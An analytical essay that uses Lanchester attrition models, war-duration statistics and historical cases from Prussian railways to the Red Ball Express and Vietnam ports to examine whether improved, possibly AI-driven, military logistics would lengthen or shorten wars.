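Vandenbroucke tested the model on the war between the United States and Japan from December 1941 to August 1945. He measured each side's weapons by the tonnage of its ships, since ships carried most of the troops, supplies and aircraft. Japan began with about 1.36 million tons and the United States with 894,000 tons in the Pacific. He calculated American reinforcements from records of when each ship entered service. He had no comparable monthly data for Japan, so he used the model to estimate its reinforcements at 59,000 tons a month.

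With five adjustable numbers, the model closely reproduces both sides' cumulative losses month by month. This fit does not test whether the model can predict a war's length, because Vandenbroucke required Japan's stock to reach zero in the 45th and last month.

The fit also depends on changing the attrition coefficients partway through. Before the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944, each ton of Japanese shipping sank 0.013 tons of American shipping a month. Afterwards it sank 0.293 tons, over 20 times as much. Vandenbroucke attributes the jump to suicide attacks and to land-based aircraft, which are not included in ship tonnage. The American coefficient fell from 0.041 to 0.009, probably because many new transport ships joined the fleet. Transports sink few enemy ships, so they make the American fleet look less effective in the model, which leaves out their main work of moving troops and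 supplies to the fighting.

Vandenbroucke's reading of Japan's strategy is more persuasive than the model's fit. Japanese leaders knew they could not win a long war against an economy five times as large, and hoped that American losses would soon bring Washington to negotiate. Historians often say that these leaders underestimated American willingness to take casualties. Vandenbroucke argues that they also failed to see that the larger economy's production would delay the point at which losses became unbearable, which put a short war out of reach as well.

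He also estimates that building about 2.5% more ships each month would have minimized the war's total cost to the United States by shortening it, but warns that Japan might have responded in ways the model cannot capture. In a 2023 draft, Vandenbroucke similarly concluded that more support for Ukraine could make the war shorter, cheaper and less destructive for both sides. In his model, this holds only if the support puts Ukraine on course to win, because support that merely kept it from losing would lengthen the war.

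### Why stalemate may be the normal outcome

Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, starts from the observation that major wars of the twentieth century tended to last longer than at least one side had expected. He keeps aimed fire but changes how reinforcements arrive. A country's population, economy and allies put a ceiling on the army it can keep at the front, an idea he borrows from ecology, where an environment can support only so many animals. New troops arrive in proportion to the gap between that ceiling and the current force:

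change in Red's force = l × (Red's ceiling − Red's force) − k × Blue's force

Blue has a matching equation. The supply coefficient l covers training, equipping, transporting and supporting frontline troops, so it is the part of these models closest to what AI logistics would improve. Like Vandenbroucke's r and b, k measures how many of the enemy one unit puts out of action in a year.

In Bellany's version, stalemate is stable because an army that suffers heavy losses falls further below its maximum size, so replacements arrive faster and it recovers. In Vandenbroucke's model, replacements arrive at the same rate regardless of losses, so a side that falls behind usually keeps falling further behind. Bellany's version suits a country with large untapped reserves, while Vandenbroucke's suits one whose factories and training camps already run at full capacity.

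If the two sides are alike, stalemate holds as long as the supply rate, l, exceeds the killing rate, k. For the Western Front in the First World War, Bellany puts k at 0.32 and l at 0.45 per year, a ratio of 0.71. If AI raised l by 20% on both sides, to 0.54, the ratio would fall to 0.59, and each army would recover from setbacks faster. Each would also keep more troops at the front, 63% of its ceiling instead of 58%. Since every soldier at the front kills, yearly losses would rise by about 7%. For the British and French, who had about five million troops at the front in the war's mature phase, that increase would be roughly 120,000 more dead, captured, missing or permanently disabled every year.

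Political exhaustion would then come sooner, according to Bellany's account of how stalemates end. A government compares the value it places on a settlement, V, with the cost of another year of fighting, E. It keeps fighting while V times the chance of a settlement that year exceeds E times the chance of no settlement. A war that has already lasted Y years probably has a yearly chance of ending no higher than 1/Y, so a settlement looks less likely as the war goes on. At that upper limit, a government stops after 1 + V/E years. If V is four times E, it gives up after five years. Raising the yearly cost by 7% shortens this to about 4.7 years. The side with the lower ratio of V to E gives up first.

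Bellany assumes that a war has a constant chance of ending. According to *Predictions of War Duration* (2025), the lengths of wars between 1480 and 1941 fit that assumption, with half of wars over within about 1.25 years. But leaders who knew this chance would have no reason to lose hope after the third or fourth year, because their war would be as likely to end in the next year as it was in the first. Bellany's account works only if leaders are unsure how likely their own war is to end.

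The fixed ceiling is a larger problem. At those rates the British and French would have permanently lost about 1.6 million soldiers a year, or nearly the whole ceiling of some 8.6 million over five years. Bellany never subtracts those losses from the ceiling, so the stalemate in his model can last forever. In a real war the pool of recruits shrinks, and a 7% higher loss rate would drain it sooner.

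### Breaking a stalemate by attacking supply

Bellany thinks armies win modern wars mostly away from the battlefield. A side can divert some effort from a stable front without the front collapsing, and use it to attack the enemy's railways, ports, factories or alliances. He points to the Falklands in 1982, where distance and British interdiction limited Argentina's reinforcements, and to the 1991 Gulf War, where bombing and an embargo cut off Iraq's supplies before the ground war.

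With his First World War values and equal ceilings for the two sides, Red can hold out only while its supply coefficient stays above 0.32. A Blue campaign that cut Red's supply by more than 29% would break the stalemate and eventually destroy Red's army. If AI had first raised Red's coefficient by 20%, to 0.54, Blue would need to cut supply by more than 41%. Better logistics would therefore give a defender a useful margin against attacks on its supply lines, unless the gain came from running down reserves.

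*Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) builds attacks on supply into the equations. Each Red unit has its own supply unit and kills at a lower rate when disconnected from it. Blue chooses how to divide its fire between fighters and suppliers. Unlike a single supply coefficient, this setup reflects that supply changes how well troops fight as well as how many there are. It also implies that the more a unit gains from good supply, the more the enemy gains by cutting it.

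### Checking the First World War numbers

Bellany takes his evidence from John Voevodsky, who in 1971 collected figures on army sizes in the American Civil War, both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. In each of them, forces grew quickly at first and then leveled off toward a limit, following the curve

S(t) = S∞ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where S∞ is the final size and τ is the time it takes to reach 63% of it. On the Western Front τ was about 1.3 years. Bellany shows that his equations produce a curve of this kind, and combines it with casualty figures to calculate k and l.

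*War Duration*, a chapter of mathematics lecture notes, notes that the derivation works only if both sides have the same supply coefficient and the same killing rate, which it calls "two big ifs". Even then, the derivation produces the curve only for the two armies combined, while Voevodsky found it for each army separately. Leveling off is also weak evidence of stalemate, since the curve for any country that runs out of recruits or ships will level off, even if that country is winning.

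The numbers are even less reliable. Voevodsky's curve is a good approximation only when the final force is at least ten times the starting one, but Bellany's British and French force grew from two million to five million. Including the initial two million in the calculation gives a k of about 0.40 and an l of about 0.37. Killing then outpaces supply, so Bellany's main example fails his own test for a stalemate. Bellany acknowledges that the starting figure is also uncertain, because France had 1.3 million men under arms when the war began and another 1.2 million reservists who were not all ready to fight. Starting from 2.5 million gives a k of 0.36 and an l of 0.41, which passes the test.

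Better supply matters more under the corrected values. With k at 0.40 and l at 0.37, small advantages grow until one side wins. If both sides improved their supply by 20%, l would rise to 0.45 and the war would become a deadlock.

### Does a larger force lose more?

Both models assume aimed fire, but the best battle records do not support that assumption. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) examines the Battle of Kursk in 1943, for which historians have daily figures on both armies. Earlier researchers had compared how much of the variation in daily losses at Kursk three rules could explain. The square law, in which losses depend only on the enemy's numbers, explained 29%. The linear law, in which losses depend on both sides' numbers, as when artillery shells a whole area, explained 62%. The logarithmic law, in which losses depend only on a side's own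 numbers, explained 54%.

Dividing the battle into phases, such as attack on prepared defenses and withdrawal, raised all three rules to about 80%. But the average daily loss in each phase did just as well on its own, so the equations added nothing once the researchers knew the type of fighting.

Pincombe and colleagues found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses moved in the opposite direction from what the square law predicts. This may be partly because commanders send more troops where they expect more casualties. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither the square law nor the linear law fits the 1944–45 campaign. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports an error of 7% for the conventional equation on German forces early in the Kursk fighting, and under 0.5% for its own more elaborate version. An equation that flexible can fit a past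 battle closely and still fail to predict future ones.

For most of the battle of Kursk, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were there. But that amount multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. If the ammunition caused those losses, then a supply service that delivers more of it raises enemy losses even without more soldiers. Heavy fighting increases both firing and casualties, however, so the correlation may partly reflect how intense the fighting was each day.

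The effect of equal gains depends on the attrition rule. Under area fire, giving both sides 10% more weapons means 10% more shooters and 10% more targets, so each army falls to any given share of its original strength about 9% sooner. Under the logarithmic rule, the enemy's numbers have no effect, so the war takes as long as before. The worked example holds unchanged only under aimed fire.

Drones may have further weakened the case for the aimed-fire model. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that Lanchester's laws now apply only in the brief moment when an army has suppressed the enemy's drones and can concentrate for an assault. Until then, a large formation attracts more sensors and strikes, and troops survive by dispersing. On such a battlefield, sending more trucks and tanks near the front also gives the enemy more targets.

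### Fixed rates, safe factories and no decisions

A constant attrition coefficient implies that a given force does the same damage in the first month as in the thirtieth, but Vandenbroucke's own fit requires the coefficient to change more than twentyfold. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and finds that a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier the next year as ten times less deadly. In Ukraine, Euromaidan Press puts Russian casualties at 106,000 in 2022 and 430,000 in 2024. With swings that large, a 10% gain from better maintenance would be hard to detect in the records of any one war.

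Vandenbroucke's model also assumes that enemy action never reduces reinforcements, but real wars damage the economies that supply them. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) used 150 years of data from 60 countries and found that a war of average intensity is associated with a drop in output of close to 10% where the fighting takes place. The stock of buildings and machines there also shrinks.

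*The Economics of War* (2026) builds this into a two-country model loosely based on the United States and Iran. War destroys part of each country's capital every year, and military spending takes income that would otherwise pay for new capital. A country that fights on its own soil therefore gets fewer reinforcements over time and reaches exhaustion earlier than Vandenbroucke's equations imply.

Foreign supplies can let a state fight longer than its own production would allow. Ćorić and Smiljanić fitted curves to Russia's production and losses of tanks, armored vehicles and artillery from 2022 to 2024. By the end of 2024, their curves showed losses at more than three and a half times production, and they concluded that Russia was approaching the point of collapse. But they did not estimate how large a deficit Russia could absorb, and they left out foreign arms because the data were poor.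 They acknowledge that North Korea alone had sent an estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million artillery rounds and rockets. Russia kept fighting in 2025 and suffered another 418,000 casualties that year, according to Euromaidan Press.

Finally, these equations include no decisions made during the war. The starting numbers determine the course of the fighting, which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes as "mechanistic determinism". In Bellany's model, governments weigh costs against benefits, but neither considers whether the other will quit first, as players do in the game that economists call a war of attrition. Vandenbroucke deliberately left decisions out because he had no theory of why the two countries were fighting and so could not say what either wanted.

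This is a serious gap for logistics because a commander with 10% more working tanks may attack sooner, save the extra tanks for a later offensive, or keep the same number at the front and send the extra crews home to rest. An early attack would increase the rate of losses on both sides, and resting the crews would reduce it.

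## What statistics on past wars show about their length

Records of past wars reflect the political decisions that the attrition equations leave out. Most researchers take these records from the Correlates of War project, which lists the dates and deaths of wars between states since 1823 and gives yearly figures on each country's army, population and industry.

Wars between 1823 and 2003 lasted from four days to more than ten years, according to freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026). The median was 139 days, but a few wars that went on for years raised the mean to 408 days. The shortest was the 1969 "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador, and the longest was a phase of the Vietnam War.

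The analysis then estimated how long the war in Iran would last. On May 13, 2026, the war was 74 days old, if the blockade that continued through a partial ceasefire counts as war. Half of past wars that reached 74 days ended by day 261, and 80% ended between day 95 and day 1,752. The typical war that reached 74 days therefore lasted another 187 days, longer than the 139 days a typical war lasts in total.

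### The chance that a war ends next month

These figures may make it seem that wars become harder to end as they go on. Hazard analysis can test this by estimating the chance that a war ends in the next period, given that it has lasted this long.

Suppose 100 wars start on the same day. Fifty have a 40% chance of ending each month, and the other fifty have a 10% chance. About 25 wars will end in the first month, so the hazard, the share of ongoing wars that end in a given month, is 25%. Each war's chance of ending stays the same, but the hazard falls to about 19% by the third month because most of the remaining wars are those with a 10% chance.

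Researchers use hazard models to identify the features that make wars longer or shorter. In an early model that included little more than the number of countries and the ratio of their populations, wars became less likely to end as they went on. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, added strategy, terrain, military capabilities, type of government and other factors. With these included, how long a war had already lasted no longer helped predict when it would end.

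They also found that military factors mattered more than the type of government. Mobilization and surprise attacks had little effect on average. Mobilization is probably the closest of their variables to a flow of reinforcements, so its small effect is weak evidence against the idea that faster supply changes a war's length.

### How much each factor mattered

Long, in *Time Present and Time Past*, re-estimated Bennett and Stam's model on 73 of their wars. In the model, raising a factor by one unit multiplies a war's expected length by e^b, where b is the factor's coefficient. For the balance of capabilities, b is −3.245. Capabilities are measured by an index of population, energy use, iron and steel production, and the size and budget of the armed forces. If one side has four times the enemy's capabilities, its share of their combined total is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the war should last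 e^(−3.245 × 0.3), or 38%, as long as a war between equals.

| Factor | Comparison | Effect on length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of capabilities | 4 to 1 instead of equal | 62% shorter | 20% to 82% shorter |
| Soldiers on both sides together | One million more | 35% longer | Roughly 10% to 65% longer |
| Surprise | Large instead of none | 49% shorter | 85% shorter to 79% longer |
| Spending per soldier | Twice the enemy's instead of equal | None | Less than 1% either way |

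Two of these conversions depart from Long's descriptions. He calls the balance a ratio of the larger side to the smaller, but the coefficient gives sensible war lengths only if the balance is the larger side's share. He also gives the number of soldiers in millions, but the size of the effect fits thousands, the unit used in the Correlates of War data.

The first row can be used to check the results for the hypothetical war in which Blue has 100 weapons and Red has 80. In the aimed-fire equations, a 10% gain for Blue shortened the war by 16%, and the same gain for Red lengthened it by 25%. If the weapons stood for each side's whole capabilities, Long's coefficient would give a war 7% shorter or 8% longer. The effects estimated from past wars are therefore in the same direction as those in the equations, but less than half as large. Better maintenance would have a smaller effect still, because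 10% more working vehicles adds much less than 10% to a country's population, industry and army combined.

The second row is relevant when both sides improve. If two armies of a million soldiers each grew by 10%, the coefficient implies a war about 6% longer, whereas the aimed-fire equations predict no change. Long's explanation is that larger forces take longer to run out if they lose people at a similar rate. Another possibility is that governments raise larger armies for wars they care more about, and would have fought those wars longer anyway.

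Bennett and Stam used spending per soldier to measure the quality of an army. It is the closest their model comes to measuring logistics, since part of the money buys maintenance and transport. Spending per soldier had no detectable effect on the length of wars, but it is a crude measure of logistics, because a country can spend heavily on its soldiers and still run out of spare parts.

Strategy had the strongest effect. Wars were short when one side relied on fast maneuver, as Germany did early in the Second World War, and long when one side fought as guerrillas. The size of this effect is hard to state because it also depended on the terrain, which had no statistically reliable effect on its own. Historians judged which strategy each country had used, and a historian who knows that a campaign was over in weeks is more likely to call it maneuver. Even so, the result suggests that if better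 supply let an army keep up a fast advance when it would otherwise have stopped and dug in, the change of strategy could shorten the war by far more than the extra vehicles would.

Long improved on the measure of rivalry used by Bennett and Stam, who had counted disputes in the ten years before each war and found no effect. Their count would have left out the First World War when measuring the rivalry between Britain and Germany in 1939. Long used a score that gives more weight to violent and recent conflicts but never drops old ones entirely. Going from the lowest score to the highest made the expected war about 341% longer, or more than four times as long. He thinks that voters and elites accept fewer compromises with an old enemy, but he acknowledges that governments may instead fear that a settlement would help the rival in the next war. Better maintenance would not change either motive,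 and no plausible improvement in logistics would have as large an effect.

### Can anyone forecast a war's length?

These factors leave most of the variation in war length unexplained. Based on the accuracy figures in the 1996 article, *Predictions of War Duration* points out that a forecast for a war that lasted ten years could fall anywhere between three and 33 years. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* corrected errors in those figures, and the corrected model was still significantly better than a naive one.

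*Predictions of War Duration* concludes that all attempts to forecast the length of wars will fail, because wars end at random, like radioactive atoms decaying. But the comparison undermines this conclusion, because although nobody can predict when a single atom will decay, physicists can measure that some elements decay much faster than others. Researchers use hazard models to look for the same kind of difference between wars.

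On the paper's curve, a war's chance of ending starts near zero and rises, and half of wars last more than three years. The half-life of 1.25 years comes from a different formula, which assumes that the chance is constant.

Forecasts of a war's length also depend on what counts as its end. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the war could last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. Baghdad fell in three weeks, but the fighting went on for eight years. The data behind these studies cover wars between states, not wars against insurgents, so a forecast based on them would have applied only to the invasion. Logistics probably matters at least as much in a long occupation as in an invasion.

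### Why wars between strong states last longer

*What Determines the Duration of War* (Briffa, 2014) borrows a method from biology, where researchers study how fighting animals decide to give up. An animal might compare its strength with its opponent's and leave if it is weaker, which Briffa calls mutual assessment. Or it might ignore the opponent and fight until it reaches the limit of what it can bear, which is self-assessment, a form of attrition.

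Under mutual assessment, a weak animal soon notices that it faces a strong one, so fights get shorter as the winner's strength increases. Under self-assessment, fights get longer as either side's strength increases, especially the loser's. Briffa looked for these patterns in 44 wars between two states, using five measures of power. He tested how reliable each link between power and war length was, but did not estimate how many days it added. The table shows the direction of each reliable link and, in brackets, the probability of a pattern at least that strong if there were no link.

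| Measure of power | Stronger winner | Stronger loser | Wider gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined capabilities | Longer (0.015) | Longer (0.02) | Unclear (0.08) |
| Soldiers | Longer (0.005) | Longer (0.03) | Unclear (0.15) |
| Population | Longer (0.01) | Unclear (0.06) | Unclear (0.06) |
| Urban population | Unclear (0.2) | Unclear (0.08) | Unclear (0.06) |
| Energy use | Unclear (0.8) | Unclear (0.3) | Longer (0.04) |

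Wars lasted longer when the winner was stronger, which does not fit mutual assessment. Briffa concludes that states fight wars of attrition. But the winner's strength mattered more than the loser's, which does not fit pure self-assessment either. He suggests that losers hold out as long as they can and that winners sometimes continue longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage another war.

Energy use is the measure closest to industrial capacity, and it gives the weakest support to the idea that production decides how long a war lasts. Neither side's energy use had a clear effect, and wars lasted longer when the gap between the two sides was wider, the opposite of what the attrition models predict. Briffa discounts this result because he considers energy use the weakest predictor of victory, but it ranked second of the five predictors in his own tests. Chance is a better explanation,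 since 15 tests at this threshold will produce about one false positive on average.

The attrition reading is plausible but not well established. Powerful states also tend to fight over larger issues and farther from home, and either could lengthen a war without any attrition. Briffa left out wars between coalitions, including both world wars, and wars without a clear winner, including stalemates. Endurance probably mattered most in those wars.

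Briffa also describes a 2009 study by Langlois and Langlois, who modeled war as a game in which each government delays negotiating, hoping the other will tire first. They tested the model on real wars, using the size of each country's army relative to its population as a measure of how much the country was willing to bear, and found that this influenced the enemy's decision to give up. Logistics software may influence the enemy less than a mass call-up, because faster repair shops are harder to see than new divisions.

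### Democracies and long wars

Long estimates that each extra point on the two sides' combined democracy score shortened a war by about 18%, but he notes that the scores for democracy and repression overlap heavily, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Democracies also seem to win less often in longer wars. Bennett and Stam found in 1998 that democracies were more likely than autocracies to win early in a war, but that after about 18 months they became far more likely to quit or to accept a draw or defeat. Nakao (2022), in *Democratic Victory and War Duration*, counted the wars that democracies fought between 1816 and 2007. Democracies won 20 of the 26 wars that lasted less than 18 months, or 77%, and three of the seven longer ones, or 43%. With only seven long wars, the gap is weak evidence on its own. If length had nothing to do with victory, chance would produce a gap at least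 this large about one time in ten.

There are several explanations, and better logistics would help with only some of them. The public may turn against a war as deaths accumulate, much as in Vandenbroucke's model, where a government gives up at a fixed number of casualties. Or democratic leaders who are losing may delay peace because they fear being called traitors. In that case losing prolongs the war, and better supply would matter little.

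According to Nakao, Reiter and Stam found that democratic armies had better leadership, initiative and logistics than their enemies, and that these advantages shrank as wars went on. If so, tools that kept logistics effective into a second or third year might help democracies in long wars. But Nakao warns that the shrinking advantages may reflect a selection effect. Democracies usually plan for quick victories, so the ones still fighting after 18 months are mostly those whose plans failed, and their logistics may have been worse from the start.

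Selection may also explain why democracies win. *Quick Victories*, which examines disputes from 1816 to 2001, argues that democracies rarely have territorial disputes with their neighbors and can therefore choose conflicts that favor them. It found that type of government did not predict victory once the issue at stake was taken into account.

The pattern extends beyond democracies. *How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev 2004) examines 104 wars between 1816 and 1991 and finds that the side that started a war tended to do worse the longer the war lasted. An attacker's early advantages fade, and a state that expects to lose a long war has reason to attack only if it thinks it can win quickly. Logistics that let the defender hold out would therefore hurt attackers in particular, although the defender would first have to survive the opening weeks.

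### Why these data cannot settle the question

Neither Bennett and Stam's model nor Briffa's includes how well an army supplied or repaired itself, its distance from home, or supplies from allies. Both measure power only at the start of a war, although endurance depends heavily on what arrives later. Japan had the stronger fleet in the Pacific in December 1941, but the United States won the war there largely with ships its shipyards completed later.

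A historian could rate each army's logistics and add the ratings to the model, but there are too few wars to detect a modest effect. Suppose the stronger side had good logistics in half of the wars, and a war's chance of ending stayed constant over time. With about 100 wars, a researcher could reliably detect a difference only if wars in one group lasted at least 70% longer than wars in the other. Detecting the 7% difference in the Blue and Red example would take more than 5,000 wars.

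An analysis on freerangestats.info found no trend toward longer or shorter wars between 1823 and 2003. In that time, armies went from horse-drawn wagons to railways, trucks and cargo aircraft, a much larger change than AI has yet brought to military supply. If better logistics consistently lengthened or shortened wars, a trend should have appeared, unless the two sides' gains canceled out or deadlier weapons used up the extra supplies as fast as they arrived.

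## Earlier changes in military logistics and the wars that followed

Even without a trend since 1823, changes in logistics may have affected how long particular wars lasted. Railways, trucks and shipping containers each increased how much an army could move. The wars that followed offer a rough test of whether one-sided gains in supply shorten wars and shared gains lengthen them.

### Railways from 1866 to 1918

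In 1866 Prussia sent its armies to the Austrian border on five railway lines in about three weeks. Austria depended mainly on one line and took about twice as long. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on July 3, and the war lasted seven weeks. Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the Prussian armies, reckoned that one more railway across the country made two days' difference in gathering an army. According to Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance*, he preferred building railways to building fortresses.

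Four years later, Prussia and its German allies brought nearly 400,000 men to the French frontier within three weeks of France's declaration of war, well ahead of the French. The historian Martin van Creveld (2004), in *Supplying War*, a study of army supply first published in 1977, judged the French rail network better than the German one in almost every respect. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that quotes this judgment, the French were slower because of poor administration. Many reservists had to cross the country to collect their equipment from a regimental depot, then cross it again to reach the border.

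Van Creveld argues that railways delivered armies to the border but did much less for them beyond it. Past the railhead, the last station the army could use, horse-drawn wagons had to carry everything. In 1866 some 18,000 tons of Prussian supplies sat stuck on the lines because nobody could unload them and move them forward fast enough. In 1870 the French fortress of Toul blocked the main line toward Paris until late September. The Prussians managed anyway, because men and horses could eat what they found in the countryside and the guns used little ammunition. As late as 1870, ammunition made up less than 1% of all supplies, according to van Creveld, as quoted in *Supplying War*, an essay marking the fortieth anniversary of his book of the same name.

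The war of 1870 also lasted much longer than Prussia's quick mobilization would suggest. The French emperor surrendered at Sedan after six weeks, but a new republican government raised fresh armies and fought on until late January 1871. Quick mobilization helped Prussia destroy the first French armies but did not make the new government accept terms. Prussia also had more trained men than France and better artillery, either of which could explain its early victories. Politics also helps explain why the war of 1866 was short, since Prussia demanded little territory from Austria, which made the peace easier to accept.

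Other historians think that van Creveld underrates railways. John Lynn objects that van Creveld leaves out naval warfare and the American experience, which probably distorts some of his conclusions. The American Civil War is an awkward omission because in 1864 a single 473-mile railway supplied General William Sherman's 100,000 Union soldiers and 35,000 animals during his campaign against Atlanta, deep in enemy territory. Sherman calculated that he would have needed 36,800 wagons to do the same. Still, the war lasted four years, even though the Union had far more railways than the Confederacy from the start.

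A railway's capacity also depends on much more than its track. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its engineers had to convert Soviet lines to the German gauge. Davie (2024) reports that by August they had converted 16,000 kilometers and trains were unloading at Orsha, hundreds of kilometers past the border. He attributes the later supply problems to unrepaired signals and locomotive depots, and to a campaign that lasted much longer than its planners had expected.

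By 1914 armies could no longer live off the land, which could provide much of their food but not shells, fuel or spare parts. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* reports van Creveld's conclusion that armies depended on their railways in 1914 in a way they had not in 1870. An army that relies on trains has more trouble the further it advances, because a retreating enemy can wreck the line. When the Germans reached the Marne in September 1914, their leading army was roughly 80 miles ahead of its railheads. The French had fallen back onto working railways and used them to bring troops from the east to stop the advance.

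For the next three and a half years, both sides on the Western Front had dense railways behind their trenches. An attacker who broke through had to advance on foot over ground that his own shells had torn up, while the defender brought reserves by train. The First World War lasted 51 months and is the clearest case of both sides improving their supply. Bellany's estimate that armies replaced soldiers about as fast as the enemy killed them comes from the same front.

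Machine guns, heavy artillery and two large alliances could have produced the deadlock on the Western Front even without railways. The Eastern Front is a partial check because it had far fewer railways for its length. Armies there moved hundreds of miles, yet Russia fought for more than three years and stopped because of a revolution at home. Dense railways are therefore a better explanation for the deadlock in the west than for the length of the war.

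By the summer of 1918, more than 200,000 American soldiers were landing in France each month, while Germany was running out of recruits. Germany asked for an armistice in October. This fits the attrition models, in which a stalemate ends once one side's replacements fall behind, although the German army had also worn itself out in its spring offensives.

### Trucks in 1944

Trucks can carry supplies beyond the railhead, but they break down and burn fuel, so an army that relies on them still finds supply harder with every mile it advances. The American armies in France ran into this problem after they broke out of Normandy at the end of July 1944. They reached the German border near Aachen on September 14, 100 days after the landings instead of the planned 330.

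The Allies had plenty of supplies in France, but most were far from the advancing armies. On August 19 the depots in Normandy held 27 million gallons of gasoline, enough for 12 days. At the end of the month about 90% of all supplies on the Continent were still near the beaches. Allied bombers had wrecked the French railways before the invasion, and the engineers could not lay pipelines as fast as the armies moved. The army responded with the Red Ball Express, a loop of one-way roads reserved for supply trucks. To find enough trucks, it took them from three newly arrived infantry divisions, which then could not move.

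According to *Transportation Developments*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the Red Ball Express carried 412,193 tons in 81 days, an average of 5,088 tons a day. Measured by distance and weight together, it performed best in the last week of September, when it had about 5,400 trucks. Each day 1,542 of them left with an average load of 5.3 tons. The average round trip was 714 miles and took 71 hours, so each truck on the road delivered about 1.8 tons per day. If the front had been twice as far away, the same trucks would have delivered about half as much.

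At a hypothetical but reasonable seven miles per gallon, a Red Ball Express truck would have burned about 100 gallons on the round trip. That fuel weighs some 600 pounds, or 6% of the load, a smaller share than suggested by the operation's reputation for burning much of what it carried. Still, all the trucks that set out in a day would have burned about 157,000 gallons on their trips, nearly half of what the US Third Army used each day during the pursuit in late August.

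The operation wore out its trucks quickly. By the end of September the army was repairing 1,500 vehicles a day. Crews overloaded their trucks, drove too fast and skipped routine checks, and tires ran short. Accidents accounted for about a third of the vehicles that had to be replaced.

Another truck route, the White Ball, shows how much maintenance mattered. Its companies normally had only 32 of their 48 trucks fit for use, when 40 would have been usual. Restoring the missing eight would have raised capacity by 25%, about four times the gain in availability that the Marine Corps reported for its amphibious vehicles. But it was obvious without an algorithm that the trucks were wearing out. The official history attributes the trouble to tired and poorly disciplined drivers, and to a plan for roadside service stations that the army never carried out, partly because it expected the Red Ball Express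 to be temporary. Warnings of breakdowns would have helped only if someone had been willing to take the trucks off the road.

From the end of November a later route, the ABC Haul, carried supplies from the port of Antwerp to depots about 90 miles away. Drivers picked up trailers that other crews had already loaded, each truck carried 8.7 tons, and a round trip took 20 hours. A truck that went straight out again would have delivered over 10 tons a day, nearly six times as much as on the Red Ball. Trucks on both routes averaged about 10 miles an hour, counting stops, so the gain came partly from larger trailers but mainly from a port only a quarter as far from the depots.

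Trucks let the Allies pursue a beaten German army across France instead of pausing at the Seine for at least a month, as originally planned. *Retrospect*, the official history's closing chapter, does not question the decision to keep going, but reports that the pursuit wore out the trucks, delayed work at the ports and left the Allied armies without proper depots, and that supply did not recover for several months. The advance stopped in mid-September, and Germany fought for almost eight more months.

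In his book, Van Creveld considers whether the war in Europe could have ended in 1944. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery wanted to give most of the supplies to a single thrust toward Berlin. General Dwight Eisenhower refused because he expected the Germans to cut off and destroy such a narrow advance. Supply shortages did stop the Allied armies, but a better-supplied attack would still have met German troops defending their own border, and no one can say how long they would have held.

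The closing chapter also calculates how many tanks the American armies needed in transit. A tank took about 135 days to get from the army's order to the unit that needed it. The armies had about 4,000 tanks and lost 11% a month, so nearly 2,000 more had to be on the way at all times. If better planning had cut the wait to 90 days, the army would have gained about 660 tanks, equal to six weeks of losses. This would have been a one-time gain, because factories would still have supplied tanks at the same rate.

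Army commanders who could not count on the next delivery made the waste worse by ordering more than they needed, which used up trucks that could have carried other supplies. Software that makes deliveries more predictable could therefore save more than it seems to, because units would stop hoarding. It would not remove every bottleneck. For example, when the railways recovered in November 1944, they brought more than the forward depots could unload.

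### Ports and containers in Vietnam

When the United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in March 1965, the country had one major port, Saigon. By the end of the year, dozens of ships were waiting for a berth. American engineers and contractors built deep-water piers at Cam Ranh Bay, Da Nang and other places along the coast. In 1967 the shipping company Sea-Land began a container service to Vietnam, and its first large container ship reached Cam Ranh Bay that autumn with about 600 containers. Cranes could lift a container off a ship in minutes, while dockworkers had to unload ordinary cargo piece by piece.

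The new ports let the American force grow to more than 540,000 by 1969 and kept it supplied 7,000 miles from home. American troops fought for about eight years, in the longest of the wars compared here, and left without having run short of anything essential. Congress and the public had turned against the war, which is why Vandenbroucke treats it as his main example of political exhaustion.

The war was long even though the improvement in logistics favored the side with far more resources, partly because the enemy needed so little. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that communist forces in the South reportedly needed only 15 tons of supplies a day from outside the country, and that a few trucks could have carried five times as much. Bombing was unlikely to stop such a small flow. These forces could also retreat into Laos and Cambodia when their losses grew too heavy,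 which gave them some control over how fast they wore out. Meanwhile the Soviet Union and China sent North Vietnam more weapons as the war went on, so the gain in supply was less one-sided than it appears from the American ports alone.

Better ports probably made the Vietnam War longer. If supplies had stayed on the ships, the United States could not have sent as many troops, and South Vietnam might have collapsed in the 1960s instead of in 1975. This is close to Konaev's prediction, but low casualties cannot explain why the war continued, since 58,000 Americans died. Successive presidents feared the consequences of losing, and better supply let them postpone defeat.

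### The 1991 Gulf War and the claim about DART

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. An American-led coalition spent more than five months building up its forces in Saudi Arabia, then fought for six weeks, with a ground offensive in the last 100 hours.

According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, an account of the software that scheduled the flights, the airlift had flown more than 25,000 missions by August 1991, carrying 966,000 passengers and 774,000 tons of cargo. The same account states that a typical mission cost $280,000 and used almost a million pounds of fuel, or about 500 tons. Missions carried an average of about 31 tons of cargo and 39 passengers, so the aircraft burned about 16 times their cargo's weight in fuel. A Red Ball truck burned perhaps 6% of its cargo's weight.

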